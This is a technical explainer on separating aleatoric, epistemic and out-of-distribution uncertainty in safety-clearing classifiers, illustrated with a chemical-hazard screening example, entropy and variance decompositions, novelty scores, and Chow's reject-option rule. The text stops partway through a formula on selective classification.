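# Aleatoric, epistemic and out-of-distribution uncertainty in classifiers that clear cases as safe

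## What a clearing classifier does and three reasons it may be unsure

A clearing classifier is a model that sorts cases into safe and hazardous. Cases it labels safe pass without further checks. Such classifiers screen drug impurities, read medical scans and check messages to and from language models. Researchers group the uncertainty in a classifier's output by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty remains because the case itself is ambiguous. Epistemic uncertainty arises because the model has learned too little. Out-of-distribution (OOD) uncertainty is doubt about whether the case belongs to the population the model learned from.

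### From an input to a verdict

A classifier that screens chemicals, for example, is trained on a list of compounds, each with a description of its structure and a label, harmless or hazardous, from laboratory tests. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those labels. For a compound not on the list, the model then computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, such as 0.97 for harmless and 0.03 for hazardous. The final figure, averaged over the models if the system has several, is the predictive probability. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, interprets it as the likelihood that the prediction is correct. This holds only if the predicted probabilities agree with observed frequencies, a property known as calibration.

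The training compounds come from some population, say the solvents and dyes that a few laboratories happened to test. The population's distribution describes how common each structure is and how often compounds with that structure are hazardous. Nobody knows this distribution, but the training data are a sample from it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, state the usual assumption that the examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution. They add that if the distribution may suddenly change, even assessing the uncertainty becomes difficult, if not impossible.

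A threshold turns the probability into an action. With a threshold of 1%, the system clears every compound whose hazard probability is below 0.01. It withholds a verdict on the others and refers them to a toxicologist or a further test. This approach, known as classification with a "reject option", is much older than today's neural networks, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman cite papers on it by Chow and by Hellman from 1970. They concede that the source of the doubt may not matter to a system that must always give an answer, but it matters once the system can decline to answer or collect more information.

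### Two unequal errors

If the classifier refers a harmless compound, the review takes a few hours of a toxicologist's time or requires paying for another test. A false clearance occurs when the classifier clears a hazardous compound, which lets the hazard through without review.

The threshold should reflect how much worse a false clearance is than a review. Suppose a laboratory counts one false clearance as heavily as a hundred reviews. Clearing a compound with a hazard probability of 3% is then, on average, as bad as three reviews, while referring it takes only one. The two options are equally bad at 1%, so this laboratory would set its threshold there. This works only if the predicted probabilities are accurate. A compound with a true hazard probability of 30% would still be cleared if the classifier predicted 0.5%.

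Needless referrals are also easier to detect than false clearances. A reviewer who opens a needlessly referred file finds out that the compound is harmless, and the developers can count such cases and add them to the training data. A false clearance leaves no such record, so unless somebody audits a sample of the cleared compounds, a classifier can go on clearing the same hazardous type until the harm shows up elsewhere. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) similarly argue in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that a wrong answer at 95% confidence may go unquestioned, whereas high reported uncertainty gives a person the chance to step in.

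### Three compounds

A compound whose laboratory tests disagree is a case of aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose half of its tests came back hazardous and half did not, and the results for its many close relatives in the training data are split the same way. The model has learned all it can from the structure, which still leaves an even chance that the compound is hazardous. Valdenegro-Toro lists noisy instruments, random processes and disagreement among the people who assign labels as typical causes, and illustrates them with a ruler. Two measurements of the same table differ slightly, and taking fifty more does not make the ruler less noisy.

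A compound might belong to a type that chemists know well but that appears only three times in the training data, each time as a harmless example. Three examples are too few to tell whether nearly every compound of the type is harmless or a third of them are not. This uncertainty is epistemic because it comes from not knowing the true probabilities. Valdenegro-Toro describes a model trained on a hundred pictures of dogs and one of a cat. It recognizes dogs but fails on many cats, and the obvious remedy is to train it on more pictures of cats.

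A novel compound is an OOD input because it contains a structure absent from the population that the training compounds came from. The training data don't constrain the model's output for such a compound, so the hazard probability may be near zero, one half or one. A classifier can therefore be confident about an unfamiliar input. Valdenegro-Toro shows that a network trained to read handwritten digits had very low uncertainty on some pictures of clothing.

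Many authors count novelty as epistemic, including Valdenegro-Toro, who lists it under training gaps. There is a good case for this, since examples with the new structure would help. But whether an input is OOD depends on where it came from, and one can try to judge that without any class probability by using a novelty score, which measures how unlike the training data an input looks. Even when the score is high, the novel compound may well be harmless, and the classifier may have given the right answer by luck.

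A single probability does not distinguish between these situations. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili would answer "fifty-fifty" to both, but a dictionary would resolve only the doubt about the word. Similarly, more training examples of its type would help with the scarce compound, while for the disputed one the money is better spent on a more reliable test.

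### Entropy and ensembles

Entropy is a standard measure of how undecided a prediction is. If the hazardous class has probability p, the entropy of the two-way choice is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

and the unit is the bit. An even chance gives 1 bit, the maximum. At p = 0.9 the entropy is 0.47 bits, at p = 0.99 it is 0.08, and at certainty it is zero. The formula treats the two classes alike, so a hazard probability of 1% has the same entropy as one of 99%. Entropy therefore measures doubt and not danger, and a system that cleared every low-entropy compound would wave through those it was almost sure were toxic.

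Entropy cannot show where the uncertainty comes from, so developers often use an ensemble, which is several models trained for the same task, for instance from different random starting points. The models should make similar predictions where the training data determine the answer, but can differ where the data don't, so their disagreement serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The numbers below are invented to show the pattern.

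| Compound | Hazard probability from five models | Average | Entropy of the average | Verdict at a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 0.48, 0.52, 0.50, 0.49, 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit | refer |
| Scarce | 0.05, 0.95, 0.30, 0.85, 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit | refer |
| Novel | 0.004, 0.006, 0.005, 0.003, 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.05 bits | clear |

The disputed and the scarce compound have the same average probability and the same entropy, and only the spread among the five models distinguishes them. The novel compound is the worrying case because all five models agree on a low probability that their training data doesn't support. They learned from the same data, and none of it contained the new structure. Ensembles often disagree about unfamiliar inputs, which is one reason people use them, but they can also agree, as in this row, and then the averaged probability, the entropy and the disagreement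 all point towards clearing the compound.

### Where the terms come from

"Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, according to TU Delft's *Uncertainty Classification*. Philosophers applied both terms to probability itself. In *The Emergence of Probability*, first published in 1975, Ian Hacking (2006) argued that Europe had no real concept of probability before the mid-seventeenth century. Daston (2007), in her essay on the book, *The History of Emergences*, writes that the puzzle for Hacking was why one word covers both a degree of belief and a frequency. Her example is a forecast of a 70% chance of rain, which can mean that the forecasters are 70% certain of rain or that it rained on 70% of similar days in the past.

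Fox and Ulkumen (2011) point out that the theory Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat built for dividing the stakes of an interrupted game of chance was aleatory, while Pascal's later wager on the existence of God was epistemic, since God either exists or does not. Daston reports that Daniel Garber and Sandy Zabell criticized Hacking's dating because they found the relevant notion of evidence centuries earlier, in ancient works on rhetoric and divination.

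Engineers adopted the distinction for risk analysis. In earthquake studies, a specialist committee made treating aleatory and epistemic uncertainty separately fundamental to its method, according to National Academies Press' *Treatment of Uncertainty*. The two usually occur together. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* gives the example of wind loads on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from limited records, so their description of the randomness is also uncertain.

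Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) argue in *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?* that the distinction matters for two reasons. It shows which uncertainties could be reduced. Also, epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, which an analyst may overlook. The second reason also applies to clearing. Whether one disputed compound turns out to be hazardous tells us little about the next, so errors on these compounds are mostly independent. But if the model has underestimated the hazard of a scarce type, the mistake affects every compound of that type, and many clearances can be wrong at once.

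Hüllermeier and Waegeman credit Senge and colleagues with explicitly using the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning in 2014, for medical decisions. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) brought it into deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Kendall and Gal were motivated partly by a fatal crash in May 2016, in which a driver-assistance system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky, in effect a false clearance.

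Kendall and Gal measured aleatoric uncertainty by having a network estimate the noise in its own output. To measure epistemic uncertainty, they ran the network 50 times with random parts switched off and measured how much the answers varied, which approximates an ensemble with less computation. In a task of judging distances from photographs, the epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 2.78 as the training set grew from a quarter of its full size to the whole, and rose to 4.87 on images from a different collection. The aleatoric variance barely changed. They concluded that only epistemic uncertainty increases on unfamiliar inputs, but their classification results support this less clearly. When a network trained to label road scenes received indoor scenes, its epistemic measure rose almost ninefold, but its aleatoric entropy also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264.

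### A disputed definition

Kendall and Gal define epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data", and aleatoric uncertainty as the part that no amount of data removes. Most later work also distinguishes the two by whether they can be reduced. This definition fits the disputed and the scarce compound well enough, but whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what one may change. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the model sees one feature of each case but separate cleanly when it sees two, so the extra measurement removes uncertainty that looked irreducible. Perhaps the laboratories disagreed about the disputed compound because some of their samples were impure. A classifier that also received the purity of each sample might then have no ambiguity left, though it would need more data to learn from the longer description.

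The choice of model causes a similar problem. If the chosen type of model is too simple to express the true link between structure and hazard, more data will not fix the resulting error, but a richer model might. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, describes two views of such error. One counts it as aleatoric because it is irreducible for the given type of model, while the other does not because a better type would remove it. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore call the usual split of entropy a modelling convention. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that defining epistemic uncertainty by its reducibility contradicts the standard measure of it.

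Some researchers would abandon the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024) argues that the distinction is not expressive enough and proposes deriving measures of uncertainty from the decision at hand and its losses. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) also derives the measures from a choice of model and loss. It quotes Sale and colleagues, who defend the distinction by attributing its alleged failures to particular mathematical frameworks.

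The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" remain usable if we first specify what the classifier sees. Aleatoric uncertainty is the doubt about the label that would remain even if we knew the true probability of hazard given that input. Epistemic uncertainty is the doubt that comes from not knowing this probability. By this definition, the disputed compound is an aleatoric case for a classifier that sees only its structure, even if a chemist with the purity records could resolve the disagreement.

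## How the three kinds are defined and calculated

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are both defined in terms of the true probability of hazard given the input, which is unknown. Researchers therefore calculate both from a set of plausible values for that probability, usually the predictions of an ensemble. A single network can produce a novelty score without such a set.

### Splitting the entropy

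Suppose five models give a compound the hazard probabilities p₁ to p₅. Their average, p̄, is the predictive probability, and its entropy H(p̄) is the total uncertainty. If we knew that the first model was right, the remaining uncertainty about the label would be H(p₁). Since we don't know which model is right, we average the five entropies to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. The rest of the total counts as epistemic:

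total = H(p̄)

aleatoric = [H(p₁) + H(p₂) + H(p₃) + H(p₄) + H(p₅)] / 5

epistemic = total − aleatoric

The epistemic part cannot be negative because entropy is concave, which means the entropy of an average is never below the average of the entropies. The epistemic part is the mutual information between the label and the model, or how much we would expect to learn about the label by finding out which model is right. It also equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between each model's prediction and p̄, so it is zero when all the models agree.

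Houlsby and colleagues proposed this split in 2011 to choose which examples a person should label next, as Wimmer, Sale and colleagues note in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022). Researchers later began using it as a general measure of uncertainty.

### The three compounds in numbers

The table applies the formulas to the disputed, scarce and novel compounds, using new predictions invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. A 50/50 prediction has an entropy of one bit, or 0.693 nats.

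| Compound | Hazard probability from five models | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Scarce | 0.02, 0.02, 0.5, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.217 | 0.476 |
| Novel | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

For the disputed compound every model predicts an even chance, so the average entropy equals the total and nothing remains for the epistemic part.

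For the scarce compound, a prediction of 2% or 98% has an entropy of −0.02 ln 0.02 − 0.98 ln 0.98 = 0.098 nats. Four confident models each have this entropy and one undecided model has 0.693 nats, so the average is 0.217 nats. The remaining 0.476 nats of the 0.693 total comes from disagreement among the models.

Every model assigns the novel compound the same low probability, so a laboratory with a threshold of 2% would clear it. Any rule based on these probabilities that referred it would also refer every familiar compound with the same predictions, so telling them apart requires a separate novelty score. *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026) describes this failure, in which all the models extrapolate confidently to an unfamiliar input and are all wrong.

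### Objections to the entropy split

Wimmer and colleagues argue that the quantities are poor measures of ignorance and ambiguity, though they do not dispute the mathematics. They check the quantities against a list of axioms, or properties that such measures should satisfy.

One axiom requires epistemic uncertainty to peak in a state of complete ignorance, which statisticians often represent by hazard probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. For that spread, epistemic uncertainty is only 0.19 nats, while aleatoric uncertainty is 0.50. Epistemic uncertainty reaches its maximum of 0.693 when half the models predict exactly 0 and the other half exactly 1. Wimmer and colleagues argue that this split reflects more knowledge than the even spread, since it rules out every probability in between, and conclude that mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance. A system that also used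 total uncertainty would refer the compound in both states, because the average probability is 0.5 in each. But in the state of ignorance, its developers would wrongly attribute most of the uncertainty to ambiguity.

Epistemic uncertainty should also stay the same if every prediction shifts by the same amount, but mutual information can change. If two models predict 0.40 and 0.60, their mutual information is 0.020 nats. If both predictions fall by 0.39, to 0.01 and 0.21, it rises to 0.062 nats, about three times as much.

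The aleatoric figure has a different weakness, because it averages over models that may be wrong. For the scarce compound, the estimate is 0.217 nats, but the true aleatoric uncertainty would be 0.098 if one of the confident models were right and 0.693 if the undecided one were. Wimmer and colleagues point out that such an average is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value.

They also question whether the two parts should add up to the total. Before a model is trained on any data, its total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both have the same scale, subtracting the epistemic part from the total leaves an aleatoric uncertainty of zero, even for a compound that is equally likely to have either label. With ideal measures, the difference would therefore be at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

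For two classes, mutual information always increases when predictions spread further apart around the same average. Wimmer and colleagues state, as a further objection, that such a spread can decrease it, but the average in their example moves from 0.70 to 0.50. A later paper with several of the same authors proves the two-class result. Two papers from 2026, discussed below, repeat the original objection.

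### Variance instead of entropy

That later paper is by Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, who treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question and measure uncertainty by the loss that a forecaster cannot avoid. Total uncertainty is the expected loss of the best single forecast. Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss of a forecaster who knows the true probability, and epistemic uncertainty is the extra loss from not knowing it. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, this reproduces the entropy split. If it is the squared error, the result is a split of the variance:

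total = p̄(1 − p̄)

aleatoric = average of p(1 − p) over the models

epistemic = variance of p across the models

For the disputed compound this gives a total of 0.25, all of it aleatoric. The scarce compound has the same total, but 0.066 is aleatoric and 0.184 epistemic. The novel compound has a total of 0.0099 and again no epistemic part, so changing the measure does not help in its case. Sale and colleagues add up the values for all labels to get one figure for the whole prediction. With two classes, that figure is twice the value for a single label.

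Shifting all the models' predictions by the same amount does not change their variance. It is 0.01 for the models at 0.40 and 0.60, and also for those at 0.01 and 0.21. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, adopt this version, saying that it avoids the violations that Wimmer and colleagues found. That claim is too strong, because variance does not peak at complete ignorance either. Predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1, which represent complete ignorance, have a variance of 0.083, while predictions that are half at 0 and half at 1 have a variance of 0.25. In their theorem, Sale and colleagues claim a peak at complete ignorance only for total uncertainty.

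Calculating uncertainty separately for each label also shows which classes are in doubt. In one of Sale and colleagues' examples, a scan showed several tumors, and the ensemble had negligible epistemic uncertainty about melanoma but a lot about lung cancer and lymphoma. A hospital could then ask experts to annotate more scans of only those two.

Variance has the drawback of staying small for rare hazards, however much the models disagree. It can't exceed p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the hazard's average probability, so it stays below 0.01 when that average is 1%. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, therefore divide each class's variance by twice its average probability. The sum of the results over all classes is roughly the mutual information. Suppose four models give the hazard a probability of zero and a fifth gives it 5%. The average is 1% and the variance is 0.0004.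 The hazardous class then scores 0.020 and the harmless class 0.0002, so nearly all the epistemic uncertainty is attributed to the hazardous class.

This score is an approximation. The exact mutual information in the example is 0.016, and Toure and Stephens provide a check, based on how lopsided the predictions are, that would mark the score as unreliable here. Their method also gives up the invariance to shifts. They consider this a good trade-off where rare classes matter most, and they are probably right when the task is clearing cases, because a disagreement between 1% and 21% can change the verdict, while one between 40% and 60% leads to a referral anyway.

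### Obtaining several predictions

All these formulas need a set of predictions for the same input. One way to get them is to run a single network many times, switching off a random set of its units each time, as Kendall and Gal did. Developers normally use this technique, called dropout, only during training, to keep the network from relying too heavily on any one unit. In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on for predictions and treating the results as if they came from separate models. A tutorial by the medical-imaging group CREATIS-MYRIAD notes that this works with existing networks, but it slows down prediction and the results depend on how dropout is set up.

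A deep ensemble consists of separately trained neural networks. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the gold standard among the methods they survey. The networks can arrive at quite different solutions that all fit the data, whereas many methods that need less computation only sample variations of one solution. Training takes so much computation that an ensemble usually has only five or ten networks. Wimmer and colleagues warn that an ensemble this small can miss plausible but less likely predictions, which mainly distorts the epistemic estimate.

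Using even five networks may take too much computation for large language models, and outsiders rarely have the training data that other methods need. Grünefeld and colleagues use a single network and calculate the gradient of its prediction, which shows how much the predicted probability p would change if each of the model's internal numbers changed slightly. If those numbers are uncertain, a larger gradient means a more uncertain prediction. They assume that all the numbers are equally uncertain and vary independently, so the variance of the prediction, which is the epistemic estimate, is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. They admit that this assumption is strong, but argue that estimating each number's uncertainty from substitute data can introduce worse errors. Since the size of the shared uncertainty is unknown, the epistemic estimate can rank inputs but has no absolute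 scale. The aleatoric estimate is p(1 − p).

### Networks that output a distribution

A network can also describe a range of plausible hazard probabilities in a single run. For two classes, it outputs two positive numbers, a for hazardous and b for harmless, which define a Dirichlet distribution over the hazard probability. The predictive probability of hazard is a / (a + b). The larger the sum a + b, the more tightly the distribution clusters around that value, so a and b are loosely like counts of examples.

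With a = b = 50, the predictive probability is 0.5, and the entropy split gives 0.688 nats of aleatoric and 0.005 nats of epistemic uncertainty, much like the disputed compound. With a = b = 1, the predictive probability is still 0.5, but the distribution is flat, which is the state of complete ignorance discussed above. The split then gives 0.50 nats of aleatoric and 0.19 nats of epistemic uncertainty.

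An ordinary classifier already produces suitable numbers when it takes the exponential of each class's raw score. It then divides each exponential by their sum to get probabilities. But doubling both exponentials leaves the probabilities unchanged, so ordinary training, which only compares the probabilities with the labels, does not determine the sum. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, therefore train the network to produce a distribution concentrated on the correct class for in-distribution inputs and the flat distribution for OOD inputs.

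This requires OOD examples in advance. Nobody can sample everything that might turn up later, so Malinin and Gales suggest using artificial inputs or another dataset as stand-ins. Whether the network then gives a flat distribution for a novel compound probably depends on how closely the compound resembles those stand-ins. Gillis and Trappenberg list a 2020 method, Posterior Networks, that needs no OOD examples because it estimates how common similar inputs were in training.

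Evidential networks, which Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, also output Dirichlet parameters, which represent the evidence for each class. CREATIS-MYRIAD warns that their training can be unstable and that they may be overconfident. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) counts them as a type of prior network and notes that prior networks typically predict less accurately than ensembles. It proposes training a prior network on an ensemble's predictions to reproduce both their average and their spread. However, if the ensemble's members agreed on the novel compound, a prior network that reproduced their predictions accurately would give the same confident answer.

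### Novelty scores

Most novelty scores rely on a network's features, the numbers it computes from an input before computing the class scores. Suppose a network has only one feature, which averages 2 for harmless training compounds and −2 for hazardous ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each class. The raw score for "harmless" is 2.3 times the feature, and the raw score for "hazardous" is always 0. A typical harmless compound then has a hazard probability of 1%. A novel compound with a feature value of 7 is far outside the training data, but its hazard probability is about one in ten million, because the probability keeps falling as the feature moves further from the hazardous examples.

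The Mahalanobis distance would flag this compound. It measures how far an input's features are from the average of each class, in units of the spread within the classes, and takes the nearest class. Here the distance to the harmless class is (7 − 2) / 0.5 = 10 standard deviations. With several features, represented by a vector f, the squared distance is

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

where μ is the class average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. An unusual combination of features can therefore produce a large distance even if each of them is normal on its own.

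The energy score uses the raw class scores z₁ and z₂:

E = −ln(e^z₁ + e^z₂)

A high energy suggests a novel input. Raw scores of 4.6 and 0 give the same probabilities as 14.6 and 10, but the energies are −4.6 and −14.6, so the energy contains information that the probabilities lack. The sum in the formula is the a + b of a Dirichlet network. Ordinary training leaves this sum undetermined, so the energy can be misleading. For example, the novel compound with a feature value of 7 has raw scores of 16.1 and 0. Its energy of −16.1 is lower than the −4.6 of a typical harmless compound, which makes it look more familiar.

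Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, a method by Mukhoti and colleagues, fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and adds the distributions together, weighted by how common each class is. The resulting density is high where training examples were plentiful. At a feature value of 7, it is lower than at the center of the harmless class by a factor of more than a billion billion. The method uses this density to detect novel inputs and the entropy of a single network's prediction to measure ambiguity.

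All three scores depend on the features the network has learned. If those features do not capture the structure that no training compound contained, the novel compound may have feature values typical of the training set.

### Two kinds or three

Mukhoti and colleagues treat low density as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. The CREATIS-MYRIAD tutorial likewise counts a mismatch between the training data and the real world as epistemic uncertainty, along with a poor choice of model and imperfect training. Malinin and Gales say that the Bayesian approach, which describes knowledge of a model's parameters with a probability distribution, also includes this mismatch in model uncertainty.

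The tutorial draws heavily on Hüllermeier and Waegeman, but their account is more cautious. They divide epistemic uncertainty into doubt about whether the chosen type of model can express the true relationship and doubt about whether training has found the best model of that type. They define both kinds of doubt for a fixed population. They compare a change of population to a coin that someone may swap between tosses. We can use past tosses to judge how uncertain to be about the old coin, but not about its replacement.

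Malinin and Gales count "distributional uncertainty" as a third kind. They call ambiguity a "known-unknown", because the model can recognize a difficult case, and they call an unfamiliar input an "unknown-unknown". Their framework has three layers. Aleatoric uncertainty is about the label given its probabilities, distributional uncertainty is about those probabilities given the input, and epistemic uncertainty is about the model's internal numbers given the training data. In practice, they fix the internal numbers at a single set of values, so the networks they test have no separate measure of epistemic uncertainty. *Regression Prior Networks* divides total uncertainty into only two kinds, "data" and "knowledge".

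For Aldomà and colleagues, the third kind is not about the label at all. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty both take the input as given, while "domain uncertainty" concerns how plausible the input itself is under the training distribution. They propose multiplying the two probabilities:

p(input and label) = p(input) × p(label given input)

They concede that p(input) is hard to estimate for complex data such as images, and that generative models sometimes give OOD images a higher likelihood than familiar ones. They also concede that the product does not show where the uncertainty comes from. A low product could mean either an unfamiliar compound or an unlikely label, so a classifier that clears compounds as safe would do better to report the two factors separately.

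Under the definitions used here, it makes sense to treat novelty as separate from epistemic uncertainty, although novelty often increases it. We usually don't know the true hazard probability of a compound with a new structure. But if the compound contains a chemical group that makes every known compound containing it toxic, chemists may be confident that the new one is hazardous even though it is OOD. The scarce compound is the opposite case, because it is in-distribution but has high epistemic uncertainty. Grünefeld and colleagues object for a similar reason to judging epistemic estimates by how well they detect OOD inputs, because this assumes that inputs far from the training data always produce high epistemic uncertainty.

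### How the split depends on the model and the features

*Position*, the paper on language-model agents, says that separate aleatoric and epistemic figures have been useful for structured tasks such as classification, but argues against using them for agents that interact with people over many turns. It also lists missing features as a cause of aleatoric uncertainty, which fits the earlier example of the purity records.

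Epistemic uncertainty also depends on the type of model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider a learner that separates two classes by drawing a rectangle around the positive examples. If the rectangle must be upright, all the rectangles that fit the data classify certain new points the same way. If it may also be tilted, some of the rectangles that fit classify those points differently, so epistemic uncertainty is higher even though the data are the same. A developer could therefore make a clearing classifier's epistemic uncertainty look lower by choosing a simpler type of model, and a low figure means little unless that type of model suits the problem.

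*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* defines the reducible part of uncertainty as the expected drop in uncertainty after an unlimited amount of new data, and shows that this drop depends on the loss, the learning method and the policy for collecting data. Mutual information only estimates the drop, using the model's own predictions of the new data, and the estimate can be far off when the model has seen few examples. The collection policy matters for the scarce compound because more data may do little to reduce its 0.476 nats of epistemic uncertainty if the laboratory keeps testing common solvents and never orders another compound of the scarce type.

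## When a classifier should refuse to clear, and whether it must report all three

If a compound's hazard probability is correct, deciding whether to clear it takes one line of arithmetic. Out-of-distribution inputs complicate the decision because the classifier's predictive probability only applies to the population its training data came from.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a false clearance costs 1,000 units, a review costs 5, and clearing a harmless compound costs nothing. If p is the hazard probability, clearing costs 1,000p on average. Referring costs 5 whatever the compound turns out to be, as long as the review always finds the hazard. Clearing is therefore cheaper when

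1,000p < 5, that is, p < 0.005

At a hazard probability of 0.4%, clearing costs 4 on average, and the laboratory should clear. At 0.6%, clearing costs 6, which is more than a review, so the laboratory should refer the case. If reviewers missed a fifth of the hazards, referring would cost 5 + 200p, where p is the hazard probability, and the threshold for referring would rise to 0.625%.

C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, derived the general rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The machine accepts the most likely class only if its probability is high enough. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives the highest acceptable error probability as a ratio of costs:

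(cost of rejecting − cost of a correct answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer)

Here that is (5 − 0) / (1,000 − 0) = 0.005.

With two classes and equal error costs, Chow's rule has two cut-offs. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a rejection costs 0.2 times as much as an error, so the classifier predicts "positive" above 0.8, predicts "negative" below 0.2, and rejects everything in between. A clearing classifier needs only the lower cut-off, because doubtful compounds and almost certainly hazardous ones both go to the toxicologist. The same paper points out that we need to know only which side of the cut-off the probability is on, not its exact value. Confusing 0.004 with 0.006 changes the verdict here, but confusing 0.0001 with 0.001 does not.

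Chow also worked out how errors fall as rejections rise. In the reprint in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), Chow notes that the slope of the curve relating the two equals the rejection threshold, so the first rejections remove the most errors and removing the last errors takes "excessive rejection". In the example, referring 1,000 more compounds with hazard probabilities just under 0.005 would prevent about five false clearances, but only one if the probabilities were near 0.001.

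All of this assumes that the probabilities are right. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Chow assumed they were fully known, and Fumera and colleagues later found that his rule performs poorly when the estimates are significantly wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off in that case and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

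Dietterich's lecture slides, *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, describe calibrating the probabilities and then applying Chow's rule, or training a rejection function directly. Developers can also leave the probabilities as they are and choose the threshold by checking error rates on labelled cases held out of training. Dietterich's general formula gives a loose bound, requiring about 3.7 million such cases for 95% confidence that the true error rate is within 0.1 percentage points of the target. For a threshold fixed in advance, finding no hazards among about 600 cleared compounds would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of cleared compounds are hazardous. Both guarantees hold only if the checked cases come from the same population as the later ones.

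### Ambiguity and novelty rejection

Chow's rule rejects an input when no class is probable enough. Later work added a second reason to reject, that the input is unlike the training data. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call the first ambiguity rejection and the second novelty rejection. The second is also called distance rejection, a term they trace to a 1993 paper by Dubuisson and Masson. An input can be novel because the training set left out some situations, a sensor broke, the population changed or someone designed the input to mislead the classifier.

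These two types don't correspond exactly to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Hendrickx and colleagues attribute ambiguity to overlap between classes, which is aleatoric, but also to a type of model that is too simple.

The scarce compound falls between the two types. Because the training data includes three harmless relatives, the compound may get a low novelty score and a hazard probability of 0.1%. A system with only these two checks would clear it. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines novelty rejection more broadly, to cover regions with "little or no training data", which would include the scarce compound.

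The type of rejection also affects how developers build the system. A filter in front of the classifier can reject novel inputs and works with any existing classifier, but it never receives the prediction, so it usually cannot detect ambiguity. A rejector that runs after the classifier can use the predicted probabilities. Developers can also train one model with rejection as an additional output.

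### Adding OOD inputs to the calculation

Suppose the classifier gives a compound a hazard probability of 0.001, well below the threshold of 0.005. There is also a 2% chance that the compound is OOD, and 30% of OOD compounds are hazardous. If p is the classifier's prediction, q the chance that the input is OOD and h the share of OOD inputs that are hazardous, the overall hazard probability is

(1 − q)p + qh = 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.00698

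This is about 0.007, so the laboratory should refer the compound, because clearing it would cost 7 on average and a review costs 5. The OOD term alone contributes 0.006, so even a prediction of zero would not justify clearing. A prediction of 0.001 would justify clearing only if the chance that the compound is OOD were below about 1.3%.

Separate thresholds for p and q do not solve the problem. Suppose the laboratory referred every compound with p above 0.005 or q above 0.02. A compound with p = 0.004 and q = 0.01 would pass both checks, but its overall hazard probability is again about 0.007, which is high enough to warrant referral.

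The chance that a compound is OOD depends on how common OOD inputs are and on how typical of them this one is. If 1% of all incoming compounds are OOD, the odds are 1 to 99. If this particular input is also twice as common among OOD compounds as among in-distribution ones, the odds become 2 to 99, or about 2%. The factor of two is the density ratio, g. Writing π for the overall share of OOD inputs and rearranging the formula, the laboratory should clear a compound when

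p + kg < 0.005, where k = (h − 0.005) × π / (1 − π)

With these numbers, k is about 0.003. On a graph of p against g, a straight line separates the compounds to clear from those to refer. Once g exceeds about 1.7, the laboratory should refer the compound no matter how confident the classifier is.

### The optimal rule for selective classification

The same straight line appears in research on selective classification with OOD inputs, where a system should reject both unfamiliar inputs and familiar ones that it would probably misclassify. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, prove that the best system rejects an input when

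a × (1 − highest class probability) + b × g > c

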